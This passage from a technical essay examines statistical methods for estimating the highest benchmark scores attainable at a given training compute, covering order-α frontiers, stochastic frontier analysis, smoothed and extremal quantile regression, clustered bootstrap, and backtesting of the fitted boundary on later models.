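Order-α seems to do badly because it accurately estimates a different quantity, the quantile among all points with the same input or less. Dai and colleagues suggest that it does badly because it uses only a subset of the data, but its average error did not shrink with 20 times as much data.

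Partial frontiers did better at high quantiles than at low ones. Dai and colleagues checked whether each curve had the intended share of points on either side. With one input and 1,000 points, the order-α frontier failed this test in every simulated sample at the 0.1-quantile and in none above the median. Forcing the order-α frontier to be concave cut its mean squared error from 1.40 to 0.88. Its disadvantage relative to quantile regression shrank as the number of inputs or the quantile level rose.

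Order-α also approaches the free disposal hull as α approaches 1, so it is a natural choice for someone who wants the hull but doesn't trust the top few points. However, the simulations only went up to the 0.9 quantile, and their inputs were evenly spread. A 0.98 frontier for AI models uses a higher quantile, and the models become scarce as compute rises.

Another drawback is that the order-α frontier can fall as compute increases, because a batch of weak models at a higher compute level lowers the quantile of the whole pool. Dai and colleagues saw such dips in data from 130 American power plants.

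### Separating luck from inefficiency

Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, objected to earlier frontiers that let a fixed share of the data lie above them, because the choice of share was "essentially arbitrary". Yet in one set of American farm data, letting 2% of observations lie above the frontier cut the estimated effect of labor from 0.60 to 0.33.

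Their alternative, stochastic frontier analysis, treats every score as the sum of three parts:

score = f(x) + v − u

Here f(x) is the frontier. The noise v covers luck and measurement error and can be positive or negative, so a lucky model can score above the frontier. The inefficiency u is never negative and covers whatever the producer did badly, which for an AI developer might mean poor data or a badly chosen learning rate. In the standard version, v is normally distributed and u is half-normal, meaning it is the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero.

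Nobody observes noise (v) and inefficiency (u) separately, but noise spreads scores equally in both directions, while inefficiency only lowers them. If inefficiency matters, scores should have a longer tail below the average than above it, and the length of that tail shows how much inefficiency there is.

One way to estimate the model starts with an ordinary regression of scores on log compute. Let σᵥ be the standard deviation of v and σᵤ that of the normal variable behind u. The regression's residuals should then have

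variance = σᵥ² + 0.363 σᵤ²

average cube = −0.218 σᵤ³

Suppose the variance is 0.00613 and the average cube is −0.000218. The second equation gives σᵤ = 0.10, and the first then gives σᵥ = 0.05. Average inefficiency is 0.798 σᵤ, or 0.08, so the analyst raises the whole regression line by 0.08 to get the frontier.

This is an advantage when model counts are uneven, because the slope comes from an ordinary regression that uses every model and doesn't depend on which models score best. In the running example, the slope would be right on average and typically off by only about 0.006, while the line through the best scores is half as steep as it should be.

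The height of the frontier is much less certain. Scores in the running example have no skew, so the correct estimate of inefficiency is zero and the frontier is the average line, with half of all models above it. Stochastic frontier analysis attributes symmetric variation to luck, even if it comes from some developers being better than others. This is reasonable when drought reduces a farmer's harvest, but much less so when a laboratory finds a better recipe that it could use again.

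Small amounts of skewness also have large effects on the estimate, because the calculation takes a cube root. With 625 normally distributed scores, a skewness of about −0.1 would be an ordinary chance result, yet it would put the estimated frontier 0.05 above the average line, as much as the gain from half an order of magnitude of compute. If faulty fine-tuning made 2% of models score 0.30 below the rest, this method would put the frontier about 0.10 above the original average, even though no model had improved.

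In simulations, Aigner and colleagues found the height of the frontier hard to estimate even with 100 observations. In data on the American metals industry, their estimated frontier was almost identical to an ordinary regression, and inefficiency accounted for less than half a percent of the unexplained variance.

### When the skew has the wrong sign

Sometimes the longer tail is above the average. The standard model then estimates inefficiency as exactly zero, so every producer looks fully efficient. *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) explains that the best-fitting frontier in this case is the ordinary regression line.

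The wrong skew can occur by chance even when the model is correct. Simar and Wilson simulated data with real inefficiency and σᵤ equal to σᵥ. Almost a third of samples of 100 had the wrong skew, as did 3.5% of samples of 1,000. When σᵤ² was only half of σᵥ², about 22.5% of samples of 1,000 had it. They criticize researchers who respond by changing the model or drawing a new sample, and recommend collecting more data instead. They also offer a bootstrap method that gives usable confidence intervals in such cases, as long as the true inefficiency isn't zero.

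For AI models, the wrong skew may be a real feature of the scores. On a hard benchmark, most models at a given compute level may score close to zero while a few do well. The ten scores from 31 to 58 used earlier also have a longer upper tail, so stochastic frontier analysis would put the frontier at their mean, 40.5. More data wouldn't help, because the method wrongly assumes a longer lower tail.

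### When inefficiency depends on compute

The regression slope equals the frontier's slope only if average inefficiency is the same at every compute level, because the average score is the frontier minus average inefficiency (*Assignment at the Frontier*, 2025). In that paper's production data, frontier estimates that let inefficiency depend on inputs implied substantially larger returns to scale than ordinary regressions did.

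With AI models, the bias could easily go the other way. Suppose hobbyists train most models at 10²² FLOP and lose 0.15 to inefficiency on average, while laboratories training at 10²⁵ FLOP lose only 0.06. Average scores then rise 0.03 more than the frontier for each tenfold increase in compute. If the regression gives a slope of 0.10, the frontier's true slope is 0.07.

An analyst can let u depend on compute but must then choose the form of that dependence, and five models at the top level provide little evidence for the choice. Related methods use instrumental variables, which are outside factors that affect the input but not the errors. *Recent Advances in Causal Analysis of the Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) describes one that replaces the ordinary regression with an instrumented one and then uses the residuals' higher moments as before. The method still depends on the residuals' skew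 to find the frontier's height.

*Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) calculates how far the assumed distributions of noise and inefficiency can be wrong before a conclusion about efficiency no longer follows. The calculation can show that a published frontier depends on the exact shape of an unobserved distribution, but it doesn't produce a better frontier.

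## Fitting a high conditional quantile

In quantile regression, the analyst picks a quantile level τ and fits one curve, called the boundary, that should have a fraction τ of the models at or below it at every compute level. The method does not pool each model with all those trained on less compute, as partial frontiers do, or assume how luck and inefficiency are distributed, as stochastic frontier analysis must.

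### Why pinball loss gives a quantile

Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, which leads to the mean. Quantile regression minimises the pinball loss, which charges different prices for errors in the two directions. If a model scores y and the boundary is at q, the loss is

τ × (y − q) when the model is above the boundary

(1 − τ) × (q − y) when it is below

With τ = 0.98, a model above the boundary costs 49 times as much as one the same distance below it.

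To see where the total loss is smallest, raise q by a tiny amount δ. Each model below the boundary now costs (1 − τ)δ more, and each model above it costs τδ less. If F(q) is the share of models below, the loss stops falling when the two effects balance:

(1 − τ) × F(q) = τ × (1 − F(q))

This simplifies to F(q) = τ, so the best q is the τ-quantile.

Take the ten scores used earlier (31, 34, 36, 37, 39, 40, 41, 43, 46 and 58) with τ = 0.85.

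| Boundary q | Loss from models above | Loss from models below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5 (the mean) | 22.10 | 3.90 | 26.00 |
| 43 | 15.30 | 6.45 | 21.75 |
| 46 | 10.20 | 10.05 | 20.25 |
| 50 | 6.80 | 15.45 | 22.25 |
| 58 | 0 | 26.25 | 26.25 |

The minimum is at 46, the ninth of the ten scores. With τ = 0.98, it moves to 58, because a model above the boundary then counts 49 times as much as one below it and so outweighs the other nine.

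Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced the regression version in 1978. Chernozhukov (2005) notes in *Extremal quantile regression* that it extends a method for medians that Laplace published in 1818. The single number q becomes a curve q(z), where z is the logarithm of training compute, and the analyst chooses the curve's parameters to minimise the total loss. For a straight line, the balancing argument now gives two conditions. About 2% of all models must be above the line, and their average log compute must match that of the whole sample. The second condition stops the line from being much too high at one end and much too low at the other.

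### A rising sigmoid

Zhang and colleagues use an S-shaped curve with four parameters:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The curve rises from a floor of y₀ to a ceiling of y₀ + L. It is halfway up at z = −a/β, where its slope is Lβ/4 per tenfold increase in compute. The fit constrains β to be zero or more, so the boundary can't fall as compute rises, and keeps the floor and ceiling between 0 and 1.

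They set τ to 0.98 and minimise a slightly rounded version of the pinball loss, plus a small penalty (a ridge) with weight λ = 0.001. They compared the sigmoid with three other curves:

- A constant, which ignores compute.
- A binned fit, with a separate constant for each range of compute. The bins hold roughly equal numbers of models and never separate models with identical compute, which keeps all the derivatives of one base model together.
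- An I-spline, a flexible curve that can bend many times but never falls.

The table shows how well each curve fits the models used to estimate it, averaged over six benchmarks and three periods. Coverage error is the share of models at or below the boundary minus the intended 98%, and the table gives its average size.

| Curve | Pinball loss | Coverage error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 4.1 |
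| Binned | 0.00401 | 1.7 |
| I-spline | 0.00400 | 1.8 |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 1.8 |

Taking compute into account cuts the loss by about a quarter, and the three compute-based curves differ little in loss. The sigmoid's loss is 2% higher than the I-spline's here, but the sigmoid had the smallest coverage error on later models.

### The estimates at 10²⁴ FLOP

Zhang and colleagues' best-known numbers are their estimates of the score attainable with 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. ProCreations, a pseudonymous Hugging Face user, reports online having written new code from the published equations, applied it to the released scores of 3,663 models and matched all six estimates to within 0.0005. ProCreations also reports coming second in a competition to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The competition's guide, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, addresses its instructions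 to coding agents, so an AI agent probably did much of the work. The re-implementation's numbers still deserve some trust because anyone can compare them with the published ones.

ProCreations also fitted the median, which shows how far the boundary is above a typical model. The MuSR benchmark tests multi-step reasoning.

| Benchmark | 0.98-quantile | Median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.828 | 0.538 | 0.290 |
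| BBH | 0.700 | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.155 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.539 | 0.206 | 0.333 |
| MuSR | 0.535 | 0.420 | 0.115 |
| GPQA | 0.424 | 0.315 | 0.109 |

The gaps are widest on IFEval and MATH Level 5, the benchmarks where post-training helps most. These are raw scores, uncorrected for guessing, and they combine every period up to March 2025. The MATH Level 5 boundary rose over that time, so 0.539 is probably too low for the newest models in the sample.

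ProCreations calls these values "sparsely supported" because 10²⁴ FLOP is near the top of the compute range, which ends at about 10²⁵. The weakness is that much of the evidence there comes from only a few base models, even though the total number of models is large. Zhang and colleagues count more than 900 derivatives of just two base models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which fall on either side of 10²⁴ FLOP.

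The penalty λ has a large effect on the shape of the curve, although Zhang and colleagues say they included it mainly for numerical stability. A separate check by ProCreations found that the released code penalises β² and adds the penalty to the average loss instead of the total. With 3,663 models, this makes the penalty 3,663 times stronger than the published formula implies. At that strength, the penalty lowers β on BBH from 1.76 to 0.37. The middle three quarters of the sigmoid's rise then spans about 11 orders of magnitude of compute instead of 2.2, while the data span fewer than five.

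Changing the penalty barely affects the six estimates at 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing it changes none of them by more than 0.025. Raising λ to 0.1 makes the BBH boundary almost flat (β = 0.012) but moves no estimate by more than 0.013. Matching the published table is therefore weak evidence that the curve is right at other compute levels.

### How smoothing raises the boundary

The pinball loss has a sharp corner at zero, which causes trouble for methods that search for the minimum by following slopes. Zhang and colleagues round off the corner. Writing u for y − q, they minimise

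(1/κ) × log(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1) × u

with κ = 50. A larger κ gives a sharper corner. They describe the result as visually indistinguishable from the original loss except close to zero. At zero itself the two differ by log(2)/50, or 0.014. That sounds tiny, but a model has to be 0.69 below the boundary to incur a pinball loss of 0.014.

We can work out exactly what the rounding does. Tan, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *High-Dimensional Quantile Regression*, describe smoothing as averaging the pinball loss over small random shifts in u. The formula above is the version where the shifts follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, with scale 1/κ. The slope of the smoothed loss is σ(κu) − (1 − τ). At the minimum, the slopes average out to zero across models, which is the condition that He, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Quantile Regression with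 Large-Scale Inference*, give for smoothed estimators in general. At a single compute level, this means

average of σ(κ(Y − q)) = 1 − τ

σ(κ(Y − q)) is the probability that a score Y plus logistic noise with scale 1/κ exceeds q. So a fraction 1 − τ of the noisy scores exceed q, and the smoothed estimate is the τ-quantile of the score plus noise, not of the score alone.

With κ = 50, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.036. Adding it widens the distribution and raises the 0.98-quantile, most of all when real scores are close together:

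| Standard deviation of scores | Rise in the 0.98 boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 0.046 |
| 0 (all models score the same) | 0.078 |

In the running example, the boundary would be 0.016 too high at every level, and its slope would still be 0.10. *High-Dimensional Composite Quantile Regression* (2022) proves a similar result for linear models. When the scatter doesn't depend on the inputs, this kind of smoothing shifts only the height. But on a hard benchmark, scores tend to vary more among large models than among small ones. If the standard deviation grew from 0.02 at the low end of compute to 0.08 at the high end, smoothing would raise the low end of the boundary by 0.030 more than the high end, making the boundary too flat.

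ProCreations' results fit this explanation well. On average, 99.4% of models were at or below the fitted boundaries, instead of 98%. That corresponds to the median best of about 115 tries rather than 34. Some of the excess may have another cause, since 51.8% of models were at or below the fitted median instead of 50%, and smoothing should hardly affect the median.

Refitting with other values of κ is a stronger check. The middle columns below show how far the derivation predicts the boundary will move from its position at κ = 50. The last column shows the size of the largest change ProCreations found in any of the six estimates at 10²⁴ FLOP.

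| κ | Predicted change, standard deviation 0.08 | Predicted change, standard deviation 0.02 | Largest change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.24 | +0.30 | 0.300 |
| 25 | +0.04 | +0.07 | 0.063 |
| 200 | −0.015 | −0.042 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | −0.016 | −0.046 | 0.038 |

At least one of the published estimates is therefore probably about 0.04 too high for a true 0.98-quantile.

Zhang and colleagues ran their own sensitivity test, varying κ from 20 to 1,000 and λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. Pinball loss and coverage error on later models for BBH and MATH Level 5 changed little except when λ was 0.1. This doesn't contradict the shifts above, because coverage is a weak test of whether a high boundary is too high. Only 2% of models are above a correct boundary, so raising it by any amount can add at most two percentage points of coverage.

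*Smoothing quantile regressions* (2019) finds that the right amount of smoothing gives a lower overall error than none, because the estimates vary less from sample to sample. But He and colleagues show that the bias shrinks with the square of the smoothing width 1/κ, and that the width should shrink as the sample grows. In the running example, doubling κ to 100 would cut the bias from 0.016 to 0.004. The released code already raises κ from 10 to 25 to 50 while searching for the minimum, so continuing to 200 or more would be an easy fix.

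### What the fit recovers in the running example

The true 0.98-quantiles in the running example (0.464, 0.564, 0.664 and 0.764) rise by 0.10 for each tenfold increase in compute. Whether analysts recover this slope from the 625 observed scores depends on the curve they fit. Fitting a separate quantile at each level, as in the binned method, gives expected estimates of about 0.46, 0.56, 0.65 and 0.69. The estimates at the top two levels are too low because the sample 0.98-quantile is just the maximum when a level has fewer than 50 models. A line through the four estimates has a slope of about 0.08, which is closer to the true slope than the 0.05 from the sample maxima but still too flat.

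Zhang and colleagues merge bins that fall below a minimum size, but this gives the same estimate to compute levels whose true quantiles differ. The top two levels have 25 models between them, so reaching a minimum of 50 means adding the 100 models at 10²³ FLOP. The 0.98-quantile of this merged group is 0.64, which is 0.08 too high for 10²³ FLOP and 0.12 too low for 10²⁵ FLOP.

A straight line fitted to all 625 models does better, because the true quantiles in this example do lie on a straight line. The standard large-sample formula for the typical error in its slope is

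√(τ(1 − τ)) / (f × √S)

where f is the density of scores at the boundary and S is the sum of squared deviations of log compute from its average. Here it gives 0.017, about the same as for the best-of-five estimates. The fitted boundary is typically off by 0.010 at 10²² FLOP and 0.048 at 10²⁵.

### Where the curve's shape supplies the answer

These errors are valid only if the line is the right shape. The five models at 10²⁵ FLOP provide little data to check that, because the chance that at least one of them scores above the true boundary is only 10%.

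Even if we knew the true quantiles at the three lower levels exactly, many sigmoids would pass through all three points. One has a floor of 0.41 and a ceiling of 0.71, and gives 0.70 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 0.71 at 10²⁶, so more compute has almost stopped helping. Another has a floor of 0.13 and a ceiling of 1, and gives 0.75 and 0.83, so more compute still helps a lot. In 59% of samples, none of the five top models would score above even the lower curve, so we would see no sign that it was too low.

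The data provide even weaker evidence against a boundary that is too high. Raising the curve at 10²⁵ FLOP from 0.764 to 0.900 adds at most 5 × 0.02 × 0.136 = 0.0136 to the total pinball loss, about as much as leaving a single model at 10²² FLOP 0.014 above the boundary. The fitting procedure will therefore bend the curve upwards at the top of the compute range if doing so slightly improves the fit among the 500 models at the bottom.

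Even the higher sigmoid falls below the true values of 0.764 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 0.864 at 10²⁶. A sigmoid whose slope is constant over three points has to flatten after them. Some flattening is reasonable on a real benchmark with a maximum score, but the analyst has assumed it rather than measured it.

### Extremal quantile regression

Chernozhukov worked out how quantile regression behaves when few observations lie beyond the fitted curve. The behavior depends on the expected number of observations beyond the curve, which is n(1 − τ) for a high quantile τ of n scores. When this number is large, errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution. When it is small, they follow a skewed distribution from extreme value theory, and the estimate tends to be off in one direction. If there is no curve to fit and the expected number is below one, the estimate is the most extreme observation.

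A regression uses these observations to estimate all its parameters, so *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) suggests dividing the number of these observations by the number of parameters. In simulations, the usual formulas based on the normal distribution worked well once this ratio reached about 15 to 20. When the ratio is below 1, the estimates can be very inaccurate.

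| Fit at τ = 0.98 | Models expected above | Per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, level at 10²² FLOP alone | 10 | 10 |
| Running example, level at 10²⁵ FLOP alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Running example, straight line | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all 3,663 models, sigmoid | 73 | 18 |
| Zhang and colleagues, models up to June 2024, sigmoid | about 9 | about 2 |

The last row uses the 436 models from that period whose base had at least ten derivatives. Zhang and colleagues' pooled fit is borderline by this rule, and smoothing weakens it further, because at 99.4% coverage only about 22 models are above the boundary. Their single-period fits and the straight line in the running example are both well inside the range where normal error bars are unreliable, so the line's typical error of 0.017 is only a rough guide.

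The ordinary bootstrap gives wrong answers for extreme quantiles however large the sample, so Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend a special form of subsampling. For the running example, their suggested subsample size is 75 models. Each subsample should have as many models above its fitted quantile as the full sample has above its 0.98-quantile, which is 12.5 on average. The analyst therefore fits the 0.83-quantile in each subsample and compares it with the 0.83-quantile of the full sample, which is well estimated. After rescaling, the spread of these differences gives an error bar for the 0.98-quantile, and their median gives a correction for bias.

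Chernozhukov and colleagues applied both methods to 1,738 days of returns on Citigroup's shares. The two methods' intervals agreed in the middle of the distribution, but beyond the most extreme 5% the normal intervals were often narrower, which suggests that they understated the uncertainty.

### Using a lower quantile

If too few models lie above the boundary, an analyst can lower τ. The table shows the large-sample formula applied to a straight line in the running example.

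| τ | Models expected above the line | Typical error in slope | Typical error at 10²⁵ FLOP | Equivalent number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 12.5 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 62.5 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 312.5 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 1 |

At τ = 0.90, about 31 models per parameter are above the line, so the normal formulas should work. The error in the slope falls by 40%.

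The lower quantile is a different quantity, though, and its slope can differ from that of the higher one. In the running example every quantile has the same slope. If the standard deviation of scores instead rose from 0.05 at 10²² FLOP to 0.11 at 10²⁵, the 0.98-quantile would rise by 0.141 for each tenfold increase in compute, the 0.90-quantile by 0.126 and the median by 0.10. A fit at 0.90, however steady, would then understate how fast the very top improves.

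Chernozhukov and colleagues describe how to extrapolate from a lower quantile to a higher one. If the upper tail thins out exponentially, the calculation is

0.98-quantile = 0.90-quantile + 2.32 × (0.90-quantile − 0.80-quantile)

where 2.32 is log(5)/log(2), because the share of models above the boundary falls by a factor of five. At 10²² FLOP in the running example, the 0.80- and 0.90-quantiles are 0.367 and 0.403, so the formula gives 0.484. The true value is 0.464. The formula overshoots by 0.020 because a normal distribution thins out faster than an exponential one. An analyst can estimate the shape of the tail instead of assuming it, but that again takes many high-scoring models.

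For most leaderboards, τ = 0.90 or 0.95 seems a better default than 0.98 at sparse levels, with the equivalent number of tries stated beside it. A separate estimate from only five models is unreliable whichever τ is used, since on average only half a model lies above even the 0.90-quantile.

### Error bars when models share a base

All these errors are calculated for independent models, but derivatives of the same base aren't independent. Suppose again that the choice of base accounts for half the variance in scores at a compute level. If one derivative is above the 0.98-quantile, another derivative of the same base then has a 17% chance of being above it too, compared with 2% if the two were independent. The 185 derivatives of Qwen2.5-14B would therefore estimate the share of models above a boundary only about as precisely as six independent models would.

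If an analyst treated the 1,115 derivative models that Zhang and colleagues list in early 2025 as independent, the error bars on that share would be about four times too narrow.

The simplest remedy is still to resample base models, each with all its derivatives, and refit the boundary each time. *Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (Hagemann, 2014) develops a faster version that keeps the original sample. It multiplies each model's contribution to the balance between models above and below the boundary by a random number, then solves for the boundary again. A base and all its derivatives get the same random number, which preserves the dependence between them.

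Neither remedy fits leaderboard data perfectly. Hagemann's proof assumes a quantile that isn't extreme and many clusters, each with few members compared with the number of clusters. In early 2025, only 17 bases were listed, and one base accounted for 197 of the 1,115 listed derivatives. Extremal quantile regression handles the extreme quantile but assumes that extreme results don't cluster, which they do when one strong base puts several derivatives above the boundary.

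Resampling bases also helps show when there is little evidence at the highest compute levels. If only one of the 17 bases is at the highest level, 36% of resamples will leave it out, and the boundary there will be extrapolated from smaller models. The spread of those refits shows how strongly the result depends on that one base. This spread understates the uncertainty because every refit uses the same family of curves. Repeating the resampling with an I-spline or a straight line shows how much of the boundary at high compute comes from choosing a sigmoid.

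## Testing the boundary on later models, and choosing which models to evaluate

A boundary can fit the models used to estimate it and still predict later ones poorly. Banks check their forecasts of trading losses by backtesting, which means comparing old forecasts with what happened afterwards. The same method works for a capability frontier.

### The test

1. Fit the boundary to the models from one period, and use the same models to divide the compute range into bins.
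2. Freeze the curve and the bins.
3. In each bin, count how many models from the next period score above the curve. For a 0.98-quantile, about 2% should.
4. Calculate the pinball loss of the later models.

If 4 of the 80 later models in a bin are above the boundary, coverage is 95% and the coverage error is −3 percentage points. A negative error means the boundary is too low for the new models. The bins have to stay fixed because an analyst who redraws them after seeing the new scores could easily merge a bin where the boundary fits poorly with one where it fits well.

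Zhang and colleagues split their leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, and then each of the three quarters to March 2025. They fitted each curve on one period and tested it on the next, which gives three tests for each of six benchmarks. They used only the range of compute that both periods covered. These are the averages for later models:

| Curve | Pinball loss | Coverage error (percentage points) |
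|---|---|---|
| Constant (ignores compute) | 0.00623 | 3.60 |
| Binned | 0.00500 | 2.81 |
| I-spline | 0.00492 | 2.41 |
| Sigmoid | 0.00493 | 2.21 |

Including compute clearly improves the predictions, since the three curves that use it have about a fifth less loss than the constant. Choosing between those three is much harder. In simulations with small test samples, *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) found that the best possible forecaster beat its rivals in only 70–85% of comparisons, so a gap of 0.00001 between the I-spline and the sigmoid is no evidence that either is better. The sigmoid's lead in coverage is also small. With 50 independent models in each bin, even a correct boundary would have an average error of 1.5 points by chance.

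### A boundary can pass by being too high

If the boundary were fixed at a score of 100% for every level of compute, no model would exceed it, so its coverage error would be exactly 2 points in every bin, lower than the sigmoid's 2.21.

The test therefore also needs the pinball loss. If the average score is 40%, the absurd boundary has a loss of 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's.

If the coverage error is within 2 percentage points in either direction, from 0% to 4% of models can be above the boundary. In the running example, a boundary with 4% of models above it is only 0.024 too low.

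Zhang and colleagues report that BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR stayed within 2 points, but that later models too often exceeded the boundary for MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval. An independent rerun of their released code gives the share of models above the boundary in each test, which is intended to be 2%.

| Benchmark | Models used for fitting | First test | Second test | Third test |
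|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| GPQA | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MuSR | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| IFEval | 0.5% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.4% | 7.0% | 3.2% | 5.1% |

On the four stable benchmarks, every boundary was too high for a 0.98-quantile, as we'd expect from the smoothing in the fit. This makes the test less sensitive to progress. If a boundary in the running example starts with 0.6% of models above it, scores could rise by 0.037 at every compute level and the test would still show perfect coverage. That rise is more than a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

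It therefore helps to compare the later share with both 2% and the share among the models used for fitting. On the four stable benchmarks, the average share rose two- to fourfold. Some increase is normal because the curve was fitted to the earlier models, but these results don't rule out slow progress.

For MATH Level 5, the boundary was too low in all three tests. The IFEval result comes mostly from the first test. When the rerun shuffled models between periods at random, the average difference in coverage error between these two benchmarks and the other four fell from 3.9 points to 0.9, so release timing seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues also found that the largest errors were concentrated in a few bins at medium to high compute, so an average over all models can hide them.

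Zhang and colleagues' conference abstract describes the boundaries as "mostly stable", which is fair for these benchmarks over steps of about three months. On an older version of the leaderboard, though, the boundaries rose sharply between the first two periods for several benchmarks, including GSM8K (school math problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

Refitting the frontier every period is a sensible precaution. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) followed 19 open models on 12 benchmarks and found that recent evaluations predicted the models' near-future performance better than older evaluations did. That study concerns individual models, but an old frontier also predicts less well than a recent one.

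### How many models the test needs

Even if the boundary is exactly right, a bin of 50 independent models has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none above it, so finding none is only weak evidence that the boundary is wrong.

To work out how many models are enough, suppose the true share of models above the boundary has risen from 2% to 5%. The analyst chooses how many models must land above the boundary for it to fail the test, setting the number high enough that a correct boundary fails at most 5% of the time.

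| Models in the bin | Number above that counts as a failure | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 100 | 6 | 1.5% | 38% |
| 226 | 9 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 500 | 16 | 4.7% | 98% |

An analyst needs about 226 independent models for the usual 80% chance of detection, and that many in every bin to test each bin separately. No base model that Zhang and colleagues list for early 2025 had that many derivatives. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take roughly 1,500 models.

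Bank regulators use the same arithmetic. Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of its international banking rules, a bank forecasts a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, and supervisors count the exceptions over 250 days. The guidance says that no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so supervisors treat up to four exceptions as acceptable, five to nine as a reason to ask questions, and ten or more as a failure. Applying the same rule to 250 models and a 0.98-quantile would make up to 8 models above the boundary acceptable, 9 to 14 doubtful, and 15 or more a failure.

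*Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) describes a more formal version that can reveal errors in both directions. If x of n models are above the boundary and the intended share is p, the test statistic is

2 × [x ln(x / (np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x) / (n(1 − p)))]

where the first term is zero if x is zero. Values above 3.84 are evidence of a wrong boundary at the 5% level. With p = 0.02, ten of 250 models gives 3.97, which just counts as a failure. None of 250 gives 10.1, so the boundary is almost certainly too high, but none of 50 gives only 2.0. The 3.84 cut-off is approximate and works poorly when np is small, so exact binomial probabilities are safer for small bins.

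Lowering the quantile helps more than changing the formula. If all scores in the running example went up by 0.033, the share of models above the 0.98-quantile would rise from 2% to 5%, and the share above the 0.90-quantile would rise from 10% to 19%. About 90 models would be enough to detect the rise at the 0.90-quantile.

### Exceptions with a common cause

These sample sizes assume that models are independent. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) warns that a sudden change in financial markets can produce many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason. Similarly, after a strong new base model is released, dozens of its derivatives may exceed the old boundary together.

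If the base model accounts for half the variance in scores, as before, the 1,115 listed derivatives from early 2025 count as only about 70 independent models. With so few, an analyst would usually miss a rise from 2% to 5%, even after pooling every bin.

An analyst should therefore report both the number of exceptions and the number of base models they come from. Ten exceptions from ten base models suggest that post-training has improved generally. If all ten come from one base model, it is more likely that this model is unusually good for its compute or that its compute figure is wrong.

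Repeated checking causes another problem. An analyst who runs a 5% test after every release will eventually get a false alarm. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, study a type of test that allows checking after every observation, which they apply to banks' risk forecasts. A simple version for frontiers starts with a value of 1 and updates it for each new model:

- Multiply by 2.5 (5% divided by 2%) if the model is above the boundary.
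- Multiply by 0.969 (95% divided by 98%) if it isn't.

If the true share of models above the boundary is at most 2% and the models are independent, the chance that this value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks. If the true share is 5%, the value takes roughly 200 models on average to reach 20. The method therefore allows early checks, but it doesn't much reduce the amount of data needed.

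### The check on 2,400 further models

Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, that were missing from the leaderboard. They took the most-liked models on Hugging Face that worked with their testing software and hand-picked recent releases from well-known developers. The old boundaries stayed above the best new scores, with the main exceptions on MATH Level 5, where the boundary had risen mostly at high compute, with little sign of improvement among smaller models.

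This is good evidence that the other boundaries were not much too low, and it covers a year after the leaderboard closed. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because a true 0.98-quantile should have had about 48 of the 2,400 new models above it on each benchmark. Either the boundaries were too high or the new models were weaker than those on the leaderboard, which is possible because people like models for many reasons besides test scores. Zhang and colleagues judged the result from plots and gave no coverage figures, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

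Most of the new models counted in an appendix are also built on base models that were already available when the boundary was fitted. The appendix groups 1,346 of the new models by base model family and names 17 families. Only three of those families, with 171 models in total, appeared in 2025, and none of the 17 has more than 34 billion parameters.

### Larger budgets remain untested

The main tests cover only the range of compute that earlier and later models share, so they show how well a boundary predicts later models within that range. They provide no evidence about how well it predicts a developer's first run at ten times the previous maximum, which is often the forecast people want most.

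An analyst can test the boundary by hiding the highest compute levels, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden scores. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does this for an ordinary scaling law, predicting the performance of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. On the benchmark studied, forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. When the fit included only models below that range, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

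Two orders of magnitude is probably too optimistic for a frontier, which is estimated from the few models near the top. In the running example, suppose an analyst holds out the five models at 10²⁵ FLOP and predicts that the boundary stops rising at 10²⁴. The predicted boundary is 0.10 too low, so about 21% of models at 10²⁵ are above it. At least one of the five would be above a correct boundary almost 10% of the time, so the analyst should require at least two before rejecting the curve. Two or more are above the predicted boundary only 29% of the time, even though the prediction is wrong by a tenfold increase in compute.

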